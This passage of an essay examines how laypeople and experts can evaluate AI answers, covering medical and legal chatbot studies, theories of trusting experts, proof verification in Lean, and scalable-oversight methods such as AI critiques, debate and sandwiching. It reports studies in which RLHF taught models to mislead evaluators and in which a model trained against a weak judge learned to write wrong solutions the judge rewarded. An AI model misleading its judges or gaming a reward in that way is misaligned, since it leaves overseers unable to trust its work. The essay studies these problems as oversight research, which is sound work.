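Something similar seems to happen in law. In *LexPilot* (2026), eight law students and eight other students read about a real civil case for two minutes, then wrote from memory to a legal assistant on the plaintiff's behalf. The law students included 87% of the details that experts considered important, and the others included 68%, although their messages were about equally long. The study is tiny and partly measures memory, since law students may remember legally important facts better. A real plaintiff remembers the dispute but may not know which parts matter.

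One remedy is for the AI to ask questions, as Simon's architect does when a client describes a house. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google chatbot that asks about a person's circumstances and refines its answer as it learns more. In a blinded comparison, 130 people with health questions of their own rated it more helpful than an ordinary chatbot, but had no clear preference about which one to use next time. The researchers did not measure whether its answers were more accurate. In an earlier round, only one of ten people had answered the chatbot's questions directly, and one participant thought they were rhetorical. The researchers then changed the layout to separate the questions from the answer, and people began to reply.

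### Accepting a wrong answer

In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) asked 115 people to judge 15 short exchanges with a medical chatbot, five of which contained bad advice. On average, participants accepted the good advice as accurate 75% of the time and the bad advice 23% of the time. They did worst on advice about a headache with disturbed vision, which 36% wrongly accepted. Only 11% accepted the bad advice about heartburn, perhaps because more people have had heartburn. The researchers, rather than clinicians, decided which advice was bad, and five examples is a small sample.

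These people were clearly better than chance, but how useful their judgment would be depends on how accurate the AI is. Suppose a chatbot is right 90 times out of 100. Using the averages above, a layperson would accept 68 of the right answers and two of the wrong ones, which is an excellent result. But 22 of the 30 answers they didn't accept would also be right. If the chatbot were right 98 times out of 100, about 94% of the answers they didn't accept would be right. A layperson's doubts therefore become a worse reason to reject an answer as the AI improves. This would be true even if the remaining mistakes were no harder to spot, though they probably are.

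*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier experiment in which 300 non-experts rated "low accuracy" AI answers about as highly as doctors' answers. The result is less alarming than it sounds. Four physicians had graded each AI answer as accurate, maybe accurate or inaccurate, and an answer with one "accurate" and three "maybe accurate" grades counted as low accuracy, even though no physician had called it wrong. The doctors' answers came from an online forum, and some were hurried and hard to follow, so the non-experts had good reason to find the AI clearer. But they seem to have treated clarity as a sign of accuracy.

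Experts and laypeople can also disagree about what makes an answer good. *ChatGPT as a mental health advisory service* describes a study in which laypeople found ChatGPT's answers about sleep more helpful than those of sleep specialists, while professionals preferred the specialists' answers. For *What Users Cannot See* (2026), experts and laypeople rated AI-written emotional support on qualities such as how well it soothed the reader. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is roughly what chance would produce, agreement between two experts ranged from 0.40 to 0.80 across these qualities, and agreement between pairs of laypeople ranged from 0.08 to 0.27. The two groups' agreement was measured with different statistics, so the gap is only approximate. If two laypeople hardly agree with each other, at most one of them can agree closely with the experts. But whether a message is soothing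 depends partly on who reads it, and a reader who feels better after reading it isn't mistaken.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people could judge a model's answers before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF trains a model to produce answers that people approve of, usually by using a second model to predict their approval. On questions about a long story, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one version of the training and from 47% to 70% with another. For computer programs, it rose from 30% to 48%. The training made the answers barely more accurate, if at all.

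These evaluators had relevant experience and mainly lacked time. Students with Python experience judged the programs, and they had ten minutes each and could run the code. Experienced readers judged the answers about stories, but they had three minutes for a passage of about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people a quarter of an hour to read.

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later found serious problems with the training (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, ICLR Blogposts). The model that predicted approval never saw the story, so it could reward only answers that sounded right. The model in training usually saw too little of the story to answer correctly. When Chandna's team gave both models the full story and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the misleading behavior disappeared. They tried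 this in one of the three settings and didn't repeat the tests on people.

The original experiment is therefore weak evidence that ordinary training makes models misleading, though Chandna and his colleagues accept that this can happen. It is better evidence about uninformed judges. A judge who hasn't read the story can reward an answer only for seeming plausible, so a model trained by that judge will learn to give plausible answers.

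### How far away is too far?

People who know a neighboring field fall between the expert and the complete outsider. In *The GenAI Wall Effect*, Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025) call the gap between two occupations their "knowledge distance". They tested its effect at IG, a British financial company. Web analysts, who regularly write articles for the company's website, competed with marketing specialists and with technology specialists such as programmers. Everyone planned an article and then wrote it, some with the company's AI tools and some without.

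With AI, all three groups planned about equally well. The marketing specialists also wrote as well as the web analysts, but the technology specialists didn't. *Hitting the 'GenAI wall'* (Candelon and Bojinov, 2026) explains the difference using interviews with the participants. The technology specialists edited the AI's drafts as if they were technical documents. They cut the "marketing spin", shortened the text too much for search engines and removed the lines inviting readers to act. One data scientist admitted having "added random stuff" to make the article sound more like marketing.

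The technology specialists might have done better by leaving the draft alone. They had standards for good writing, but these came from another kind of document, and applying them made the articles worse. An outsider who knew nothing about marketing might have been less tempted to interfere.

The experiment was small, though. *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts* (Rand, 2026) reports 78 participants, or about 13 for each combination of occupation and AI access if they were split evenly. With so few people, finding no significant difference between two groups doesn't show that they were equally good. Still, the marketing specialists' strong results are encouraging, since they suggest that a judge may need only knowledge of a related field.

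### Telling the doctor from the quack

In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates argues that people who can't judge an answer can't judge its source either. He and Critias are discussing whether there could be a general knowledge of what people know and don't know. Socrates points out that a doctor's knowledge is about health and disease, so to test a supposed doctor, one would have to examine whether what he says about these is true and whether his treatments are right. Only another doctor could do that, he argues, so a layperson can't tell a doctor from a quack.

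The essayist and programmer Paul Graham describes a modern version in *Made in USA* (2004), which he calls the design paradox. A company whose managers have bad taste can't fix its ugly products by hiring a great designer, because the managers won't recognize one. They would misjudge the portfolio, and Graham thinks awards and past jobs depend more on fashion and connections than on ability. (Wentworth's client, who orders seven perpendicular lines, has the same trouble with experts.)

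Both arguments assume that the only good evidence about an expert is the content of the expert's work. The philosopher Alvin Goldman denied this in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). He imagined a novice facing two experts who disagree, and listed five kinds of evidence the novice could use to decide which one to trust. All five apply to AI systems, though some apply better than others.

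A novice usually can't tell whether a technical premise is true, but may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other avoids them. Goldman thought this was some evidence of who knew more. It is weaker evidence about an AI, which can write a fluent reply to almost any objection, good or bad. An AI's stated confidence isn't much help either. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) tested three systems on 60 cases about Indian contract law. Meta AI gave confident wrong answers in 19 cases and ChatGPT in four. Meta AI's average stated confidence was 9.1 out of 10.

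**Agreement among experts.** Suppose two advisers are each right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and their mistakes are independent. They will both be right 64% of the time and both wrong 4% of the time, so when they agree, the chance that they are right is

0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04) ≈ 94%

If the second adviser just repeats the first, the chance stays at 80%. Goldman used this kind of reasoning to show why a guru's thousand followers may add nothing to the guru's word. Asking one AI the same question three times is much like asking a guru's followers. Asking systems from different companies is better, but they have learned from much of the same text, so the chance will be somewhere between 80% and 94%.

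**Appraisals by other experts.** Experts' appraisals of a doctor include degrees and licenses. For an AI, they are mostly test results, and an AI judge can't simply replace the experts who provide them. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), AI judges generally agreed with clinicians on the best tool but ranked the others differently. Test conditions can also differ from ordinary use. The 95% in the table above is a chatbot's score when reading a doctor's description, and members of the public don't write like that. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) makes the same criticism of legal benchmarks, which seem to be designed for systems used by lawyers. People without lawyers are more likely to write prompts that lead to errors and less likely to notice the errors.

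**Interests and biases.** A surgeon who is paid per operation has a reason to recommend surgery. A chatbot's developer wants customers to come back, and training it on people's approval can favor answers they like to hear. Users can protect themselves a little by hiding which answer they want. For example, a tenant could describe a dispute neutrally and ask for the best case for each side, without saying which side is theirs.

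Goldman considered an expert's track record perhaps the best evidence, and it directly answers Socrates. A layperson who can't calculate the date of an eclipse can still check a prediction by looking up on the day. AI is cheaper to test this way than human experts. A small insurer can give an AI 200 old claims whose outcomes the insurer already knows, while no human consultant would assess them for free. However, the developer may replace the model next month, and success on one task may not carry over to a similar one. Stories from other users are a poor substitute for testing. In the Reddit posts studied for *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026), users who described the outcome of using AI for legal problems reported good results about 20 times as often as bad ones. But these outcomes are self-reported, and someone who lost a good claim because of a chatbot may never find out.

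Goldman's list refutes the claim that only a doctor can recognize a doctor. But a novice may not have enough evidence in a particular case, and Goldman called the outlook mixed.

### When nobody outside can read the result

How much a track record helps depends on whether an outsider can tell success from failure. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen discusses this in *Cognitive islands and runaway echo chambers* (2020). Some fields have a test whose result anyone can see, such as whether a bridge stands or an aircraft flies. Other fields have no such test of their own but are connected to a field that does. Few people can evaluate a paper on fluid dynamics, but engineers use fluid dynamics to design aircraft, and anyone can see that the aircraft fly.

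Nguyen calls a field with neither kind of test a *cognitive island*. His examples include morality and art. To find a good adviser there, people have to rely on their own judgment of the subject, which is what they wanted help with. They can still, for example, look for advisers whose reasoning is coherent. But somebody with slightly bad judgment may choose a slightly bad adviser, whose advice makes their judgment worse, so that they choose an even worse adviser next time. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber, and it can happen even when everyone acts in good faith.

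An AI could speed this up. A person who asks a chatbot whether their novel is any good, revises it as suggested and asks again can go through ten rounds in an evening without any outside reader telling them that the book is getting duller. The remedy is to tie the judgment to something outsiders can observe. For the novel, that might be whether ten strangers finish it, though they may finish a bad book or abandon a good one.

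Economists have a related idea about single purchases. Buyers can inspect a *search good*, such as a chair, before paying for it. They learn the quality of an *experience good*, such as a restaurant meal, by using it. In 1973, Michael Darby and Edi Karni added a third kind, the *credence good*, whose quality the buyer can't judge even after using it. A driver whose car runs well after a $600 repair still doesn't know whether a $150 repair would have been enough.

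Anyone can tell whether a car starts, so car repair isn't a cognitive island. But an individual repair is still a credence good, because seeing that the problem is gone doesn't show that the repair was necessary. Much medical advice from an AI is hard to judge for the same reason. Someone who follows it and recovers from a cough in ten days would usually have recovered without it.

Uwe Dulleck and Rudolf Kerschbamer's *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (2006) analyzes when such markets can work. Suppose the small repair costs the mechanic $100 and sells for $150, while the large one costs $400 and sells for $600. The mechanic earns $50 on the small repair and $200 on the large one, and so has a reason to recommend the large one. If the large repair sold for $450 instead, the mechanic would earn $50 either way and would have no financial reason to lie. This works only if customers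 can verify which repair they got. Another solution is liability, which makes the seller pay if the repair doesn't fix the problem.

In 2011 Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Matthias Sutter tested these ideas in a laboratory market with 936 participants. Liability made a large difference, while letting customers verify what they had received made little or none. Competition lowered prices but didn't by itself make the market more efficient. These results give someone with an AI's answer a reason to pay a professional who is liable for mistakes, preferably one who charges a fixed fee and doesn't sell the treatment. However, while a customer can hold the mechanic responsible for a car that won't start, they can't easily do so for an unnecessary repair that nobody discovers.

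### What to buy first

Suppose a small bakery uses an AI to write labels for 40 packaged cakes. The owner can check the spelling and compare each label with the recipe, but doesn't know food law. A consultant charges $100 an hour and needs 20 minutes to check a label, so checking all 40 would take over 13 hours and cost about $1,330. The consultant could instead spend three hours writing a list of what every label must contain, for $300, and the bakery's staff could check the labels against it.

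The list is better value because the bakery can use it 40 times. It also helps staff catch mistakes the owner would miss. If a recipe includes marzipan and the label reads "marzipan", the owner would see a match. But the consultant's list tells staff to break down bought-in ingredients and name the allergens in them, which would show that the label has to mention almonds. The bakery should then pay the consultant another $200 to check six finished labels. If any of those contain a mistake, either the list is incomplete or the staff are misusing it, and the other 34 labels need to be checked again.

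There is some support for starting with the statement. In *The Expert Validation Framework (EVF)*, Gren and Dobslaw (2026) recommend that companies have subject experts specify what an AI system should do before anyone builds it. They report from experience, without measurements, that companies tend to rush this step. They also say that a system typically needs three to five rounds of correction before the experts are satisfied, so even an expert's first statement is usually incomplete. Beginners seem willing to use a good statement when they have one. *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other* (2024) mentions a study in which students working with an AI on harder tasks reused the expert-written description about 40% of the time.

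Consulting an expert only after the work is finished can waste effort. In *Domain Experts Dominate AI* (2026), a blogger describes reviewing a colleague's AI-generated software for exchanging messages between trading firms. It came with tens of thousands of lines of tests, but it accepted only messages in the standard format, and real firms add their own fields. The colleague had never run such a system and didn't know this. Somebody who had could have explained the requirement in a short conversation before the AI wrote anything.

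An expert's check of the answer should come first when a good statement of the problem already exists. A shopkeeper who has an AI fill in a tax return doesn't need an accountant to decide what the return is for. The check is also the better thing to pay for when a single decision has serious consequences, as long as the expert hears about the situation as well as reading the answer. A lawyer who sees only a contract can say whether it is valid, but one who also hears that the business partners are about to divorce may say that they need a different contract.

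Bean and colleagues found that chatbots given a complete description of a case named a relevant condition 95% of the time but chose the right level of urgency only 56% of the time. A patient who wants to know what the problem might be would therefore gain most from help with the description. For urgency, the patient needs someone to check the answer, because a better description can't fix the chatbot's errors. Newer models have presumably improved on both tasks, but a patient can still ask whether the description or the chatbot's answer is more likely to be the problem.

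Suppose a man's ankles have swollen since he began taking amlodipine, a common drug for high blood pressure, and a chatbot tells him that the swelling is a side effect. He can confirm from the leaflet that the drug can cause swelling, and from his calendar that the dates fit, but he can't tell what other causes would fit too. He would therefore learn most by asking a pharmacist what other facts would change the answer. Asking takes a few minutes and may cost nothing. The pharmacist will want to know whether both legs are swollen and whether he is short of breath, since swelling in one leg can mean a blood clot and breathlessness can mean trouble with the heart or lungs. If he has either of these symptoms, he should get medical help at once instead of asking the chatbot again.

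## Judging work that exceeds every evaluator's competence

A pharmacist can often tell whether a chatbot's advice about swollen ankles is right. For some problems nobody can play that part, because the AI is more capable than anyone who might check its work. What an evaluator can still do depends on which of these descriptions fits:

1. The evaluator could have solved the problem.
2. The evaluator couldn't have solved it, but can check a solution.
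3. The evaluator can't check a solution, but can state the problem and leave the checking to a machine.
4. The evaluator can't state the problem.

### When the evaluator could have solved it

An evaluator who knows a subject well enough can work out the answer independently and compare. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) used this method on 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics, supplied by specialists who had already solved them. A typical problem takes a world expert up to about a day without AI. One problem adapts a calculation about a kind of black hole from five dimensions to four, which took one of the original paper's authors about a day.

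OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got the right final answer to 49 of the 50 problems. The graders had at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they consulted the specialists, they found that all of those errors were in the specialists' solutions. The graders seem to have rechecked only the answers where Astra and the specialist disagreed, so they could easily have missed a mistake that both had made.

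Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, found the same pattern when physicists re-examined six published benchmarks. In three that draw on existing exercises and exams, the physicists reviewed 152 cases in which a model had apparently failed. They blamed the model for four of these, and the grading or the question for the other 148. One automatic grader gave no credit for a rope tension of *P*/(3√6) because the answer key had √6*P*/18, which is the same quantity.

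Questions written by experts had flaws too. The physicists repaired 29 of the 50 problems in a benchmark on condensed matter theory, for instance by adding a missing assumption, and removed another. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol then scored 87.2%, up from 61.0%.

A similar rise on the physics questions of Humanity's Last Exam, from 47.3% to 78.7%, is less informative. The physicists reviewed only the questions the model kept failing, and removed 86 of the 202 questions in the set. Removing that many failures would alone raise the score to about 82%, and any flawed question on which the model's answer happened to be marked correct stayed in.

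As models improve, experts who disagree with them are more often wrong, even if the experts are as accurate as ever. Suppose a specialist is wrong 5% of the time and a model 20% of the time, independently, and two wrong answers never match. When they disagree, the model is right about 17% of the time, so the specialist is usually justified in marking it wrong. If the model's error rate falls to 2%, it is right in about 71% of disagreements, and a disagreement becomes a reason to redo both calculations.

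### When the evaluator can only check

In February 2026, OpenAI ran a model on the ten problems of First Proof, a challenge leading mathematicians set in their own specialties. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), the correctness of such proofs is "hard to establish without expert review". A specialist can often follow a proof they would never have found, but they need to know the results it relies on and where arguments of that type tend to go wrong.

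The supply of such specialists is running short. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts reporting solutions or progress on 372 problems. Its models worked for about three hours on each result, according to an OpenAI figure that the mathematician Benjamin Friedman cites in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). A referee who needed a week for each manuscript would take almost 14 years to read them all. Many of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but the code didn't always state the paper's main theorem.

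OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. A referee who read only one of the dependent papers, and took the construction on trust, could have approved it without making a mistake. The quick discovery of the error is reassuring, but nobody could have read the rest in a day, so three out of 722 isn't an estimate of the error rate.

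Friedman objects that people treated the problems as solved on the day of the release, before mathematicians had any chance to verify the solutions.

### When only a machine can check

Cook estimates in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* that translating OpenAI's 166-page Navier–Stokes paper into Lean by hand would take 132,800 hours, or about 66 years for one person working full time. OpenAI completed the translation in 17 hours. The estimate assumes that a page of research takes 20 times as much work as a page of an undergraduate textbook, which is only a guess. Even if the estimate is ten times too high, few journals could have arranged for people to do the work.

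An evaluator who uses Lean to check the proof still has to read the theorem's formal statement, and in this case has to know enough about fluids to notice that the statement allows an outside force.

Friedman has a more basic objection. He believes results that Lean has verified, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority" because he doesn't *know* a result is true until he has studied it and convinced himself. He takes this standard from Descartes and illustrates it with an example from the mathematician David Bessis. A straight line can cross a circle at no more than two points, and people become convinced of this by trying to picture a third crossing and failing. Lean can certify the claim without anyone having that experience.

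Lean differs from a human authority in that anyone can rerun its checks. A reader who doubts a Lean proof can check it again on another computer, with a kernel that somebody else wrote, whereas a patient can't replay a doctor's reasoning. The verdict therefore doesn't depend on anyone's reputation. In practice, most people will rely on others to rerun the check, particularly when a proof needs 500 gigabytes of memory.

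This reply seems to answer the worry about trust. Mathematicians regularly cite theorems whose proofs they have never studied. If accepting a Lean proof is an appeal to authority, so is accepting a colleague's theorem, which has usually been checked less. But Friedman is right that a certificate can't replace understanding, and people may need that understanding to state the next problem.

Outside mathematics, evaluators can sometimes check work by measuring its result. Huyen, in *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*, recommends this where possible, noting that seeing who won a chess game is easier than judging a single move. Huyen therefore expects more work to become measurable as AI systems learn to finish whole tasks rather than parts of them. This is a good reason for optimism about tasks such as reducing a building's energy use, but measurement won't help with an essay unless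 someone can say what a good one would achieve.

### When the evaluator can't state the problem

Suppose a town council asks an AI to assign children to schools fairly. The councillors can't say exactly what "fairly" means, so they can't give a machine a statement of it. Knowing the local families and having experience with allocation rules that went wrong elsewhere would help, but nobody can list in advance everything the councillors need to know. They can still react to particular assignments, for example by objecting when a child who lives next door to one school has to cross town to another.

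In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk from the early days of this research, Leike uses economic policy as an example of work that people already evaluate badly. He doubts that anyone has a good system for telling which policies are good. Alignment research may have the same difficulty.

### Critiques written by AI

*Scalable oversight* methods are meant to let weaker evaluators judge the work of stronger systems. The evidence for them comes from experiments, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using such a method in production.

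The simplest method is to have an AI criticize the work:

1. One AI produces something, such as a program.
2. Another AI points to a specific fault and explains how to confirm it, for example with an input that makes the program crash.
3. The evaluator tries the input.
4. If the program crashes, the evaluator rejects it or sends it back.

Leike's talk describes a way to measure whether critiques help. Researchers take a real answer and introduce a flaw. They show each evaluator either the original or the damaged version, at random, with or without AI help, and see who finds the flaw. In an early experiment with summaries, people found more flaws when they had AI-written critiques. A member of Leike's audience objected that people or AI assistants might learn to recognize tampering without getting any better at finding natural mistakes.

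Researchers can use this kind of test on essays and plans because it requires only agreement that the damaged version is worse, not an answer key. In the experiment with summaries, researchers planted flaws only in the answers. They could also damage the problem statement, for instance by deleting a condition from one of Erdős's problems, and see whether critiques help people notice.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) replaced the human evaluator with a weaker AI. They used 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles, and tested five pairings of a strong model with a weak judge. The strong model proposed an answer and defended it. In half of the comparison, a critic also said whether it agreed with the answer and why.

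The critic helped in three of the five pairings. It raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, on a measure that gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong answers, mainly because the judge endorsed fewer wrong ones. In the other two pairings it made no difference. The critic in those pairings was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's opinion instead of testing it. Further rounds of argument had no measurable benefit. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the result suggests checking two things before relying on a critic, whether it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong and whether the judge will test its claims.

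Every problem in that experiment had an answer that a program could check. Reviewing a scientific paper is closer to a task without a settled answer. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed human and AI reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The AI reviewers made more incorrect points than the top-rated human reviewer, but their correct points were more often significant and well supported. About a quarter of their points resembled nothing in the human reviews. But the scientists could still tell good criticisms from bad ones, so the study can't show what happens when the work is beyond every evaluator's ability to judge.

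### Debate before a weaker judge

In *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, the evaluator hears both sides:

1. Two equally capable AI systems receive opposite answers to a question.
2. Each defends its own answer and attacks the other's over several rounds.
3. A judge who is less capable than either of them picks a winner.
4. If the debate is part of training, the winner receives a reward.

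The hope is that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie. The idea resembles an interactive proof, except that nobody can calculate the chance of fooling the judge.

In early experiments, short debates about a text didn't help people answer questions about it. Later debates did help when the debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see. The improvement may show only that debaters are good at finding quotations.

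*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate with 507 people across five experiments. The debates covered ten little-known developments, such as mirror life, a proposed form of life built from mirror-image molecules. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. The researchers arranged for about half of the participants to start with a false belief about the topic.

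| Who argued | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Two debaters | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One adviser, assigned to either answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The improvement after debate is real progress for people who started with false beliefs. Correct answers rose from 38 to 53 out of 92 (57.6%), but with so few people, that isn't clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Combining several judges' votes, weighted by confidence, raised the figure to 65.3%. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this drop could be due to chance.

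Debate might still be useful for training AI even if it gives the judge only a small advantage. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems, using a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge rated highly, so its rewards rose while its accuracy fell. When a critic argued against each solution, the judge's verdicts stayed accurate for much longer.

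At its best, the model reached 74.7% accuracy with a critic and 72.6% without one. Training with the answer key instead of a judge reached 77.3%, so the critic recovered about 45% of the difference:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45

How long the two-point difference lasted matters more than its size, because without an answer key, developers can't see when accuracy peaks and so don't know when to stop training. In early trials, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length, because the judge favored long critiques, so the researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words. A critique that short can leave out an explanation the judge needs.

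Debate also tends to work less well as the gap in ability grows. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) tested four oversight games. The evaluator became less likely to succeed in all of them as the system it was overseeing grew stronger, although debate held up best.

All these debates were about questions with settled answers. Carro's team wrote one true and one false statement for each item, and Kenton's team measured accuracy against an answer key. Kenton and colleagues caution that results may differ on ambiguous tasks. In the case of the council's school places, for example, two debaters could both be right because each used a different meaning of "fair", and the judge would be choosing between those meanings while believing they were deciding a question of fact.

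### Non-experts with an assistant

Another type of experiment tests whether AI help can make up for missing expertise. Researchers call it *sandwiching*, because the AI's ability lies between that of the non-experts and that of the experts:

1. Researchers choose a task that experts do well and that the AI and non-experts do less well.
2. Non-experts do the task, or supervise the AI doing it, with AI help but no expert help.
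3. Experts, or answers that experts have supplied, determine how well they did.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) describes an experiment in which people answered multiple-choice questions while chatting with an unreliable model. They did substantially better than both the model alone and people who answered without its help.

This sounds like successful oversight, but a simpler strategy can produce the same pattern. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest, scoring 55%. A model scores 70%, and does equally well on the questions the person knows and the ones they don't. If the person answers what they know and copies the model otherwise, they score

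0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 82%

A person working with an AI can outperform both the person alone and the AI alone by correcting it on questions they can answer and accepting its answers on the rest, without catching any errors on the questions they couldn't answer. This strategy doesn't help a person supervise a model that knows more than they do about everything. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzes earlier work and suggests that the strategy probably contributed to its positive results. In the paper's main experiment, participants became more confident in the AI's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. The paper tested only simple methods, so this result isn't evidence against better ones.

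If no single expert can judge an answer, several may be able to judge it between them. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) has specialists rule out wrong options in their own fields. A cardiologist may not know what disease a patient has but can say that it isn't heart failure. In the simplest case, a question has *K* options, and specialists are equally likely to rule out any of the *K* − 1 wrong ones. If the AI chooses the ruled-out option in a fraction *q* of cases, its error rate is

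(*K* − 1) × *q*

With four options and *q* = 5%, the AI is wrong about 15% of the time, although nobody has identified any of the right answers. But the method needs a list of options that includes exactly one right answer, so someone must already have posed the question well.

In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), a non-expert who wants some software but doesn't know enough to specify it steers a model that writes the requirements. An expert then scores how closely the document matches what the non-expert intended. This is much closer to the council's situation, but the scoring assumes that the non-expert already has an intention to compare the document with. The councillors may not have one until they see the alternatives.

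Oversight experiments rarely use tasks that exceed every evaluator's competence. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) observes that many tests have used material such as grade-school word problems, which is unlike the difficult work people will need help judging.

### When the AI also writes the statement

AI systems already write both formal statements and proofs. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI as saying that an early version of Astra found the results, helped people write the papers, and then translated the results into Lean. A misunderstanding at the start of such a process could pass unchanged into both the paper and the Lean statement, and the two would still agree with each other.

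For famous open problems, people can compare the AI's statement with existing statements. The council can't do this, but it can test whatever the AI proposes. Suppose the AI defines an assignment as fair if no two children would both prefer to swap schools.

**Small cases.** If two schools have one place each and two children both want the same school, whoever gets it won't want to swap. The definition therefore accepts either assignment, including one that sends the child who lives next door to that school across town. A councillor can object to this without knowing any allocation theory.

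**Agreement between independent systems.** The council asks an AI from another company for its own definition. The AI proposes that no child should miss a place they want because it went to a child who lives farther away. The two definitions give different results for the child next door, so the council learns that it has a choice to make.

**Consequences.** The council might like to adopt both rules, and asks whether they can always hold together. An AI could answer with a counterexample. Three schools have one place each, and three children live at different distances from them:

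| School | Nearest child | Next | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park | Ada | Cy | Bo |
| Mill | Bo | Ada | Cy |
| Hill | Bo | Ada | Cy |

Ada's order of preference is Mill, Park, Hill. Bo and Cy both prefer Park, then Mill, then Hill. The distance rule allows only one assignment, with Ada at Park, Bo at Mill and Cy at Hill. But Ada and Bo would both like to swap. If they do, Bo takes the place at Park that Cy wants, although Cy lives nearer. No assignment satisfies both rules, and the councillors can confirm this by checking all six. They now have to decide which rule matters more.

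Disagreement was useful here because it showed that there was a choice between definitions of fairness. If both systems had proposed the distance rule, the council might have concluded that this was what fairness meant. But neither definition keeps brothers and sisters together, and two AI systems could easily overlook the same thing.

Measurements suggest that AI judges often make the same errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports error correlations between 0.66 and 0.97 for juries made up of a single model, where 0 means independent errors and 1 means identical ones. If three judges were each right 80% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right 89.6% of the time. With a correlation of 0.7, that falls to about 80.5% under the study's statistical model, so the two extra judges barely improve accuracy.

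Mixing models from different companies has limited benefit. The same study found that mixed juries also did worse than independent judges would. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best three-judge jury was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more often than the best single judge. In the study of reviewers of scientific papers, the points raised by two AI reviewers overlapped by 21.0%, compared with 3.1% for two humans.

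Diversity among judges can still help when they discuss a case. Carro and colleagues found that in panels of seven copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time and switched to one 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed models and personas, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%.

Even perfect agreement between models wouldn't show what people wanted. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) points out that two models can agree that a political answer is "balanced" when an expert would say it isn't. The council should therefore treat agreement as a reason to try harder cases, and have people who didn't write the definition look for those cases.

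### Who will still know how to state problems?

Experts usually learned to state problems by solving them. Friedman recalls describing a problem to a famous mathematician, who identified the conditions it needed in one conversation. Friedman and his advisor had taken months to find them. Friedman attributes the difference to many years of forming and correcting mental pictures.

If AI does all the solving, people may not get this practice. Chandra and colleagues write that some of their 50 problems would until recently have made good first projects for young researchers, but that assigning them is no longer appropriate unless everyone understands that the purpose is training. Students could still practice on problems with known answers, as they always have, but they would lose the chance to obtain an original result, which used to be part of the reward.

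Chess is an encouraging precedent, since people still become very good at it decades after computers surpassed them. But chess players compete against each other, and spectators and sponsors care about who wins. It is less obvious who will pay someone to spend five years learning to do calculations that AI can do for $3 each. Any loss of expertise would also take time to appear, because the specialists who corrected their own solutions in 2026 had mostly learned physics before AI could do such work. In 2046, people who are now students will have to do that job.

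People would probably lose some kinds of knowledge more than others. The First Sea Lord could say how fast a battleship should be without being able to design its engines, and a baker will still know what the bakery's labels are for. The knowledge most at risk is the kind people pick up from failed attempts, such as which of a theorem's conditions is essential, or which sensor reading can be wrong on a wet runway.

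AI may eventually supply that knowledge too. Chandra and colleagues report that AI agents asked for new physics problems dwell on details people find uninteresting, and are poor at replacing a problem that is too hard with an easier one still worth solving. These are impressions from using the agents, not measurements, and the weaknesses may not last long.

Leike's talk describes the ambition of having machines do all the intellectual work of evaluation, so that people only have to express their preferences. Leike says this is very hard for complex tasks, because people have to understand what is going on before they can say what they want. The councillors, for example, couldn't have chosen between distance and swapping before somebody showed them Ada, Bo and Cy.

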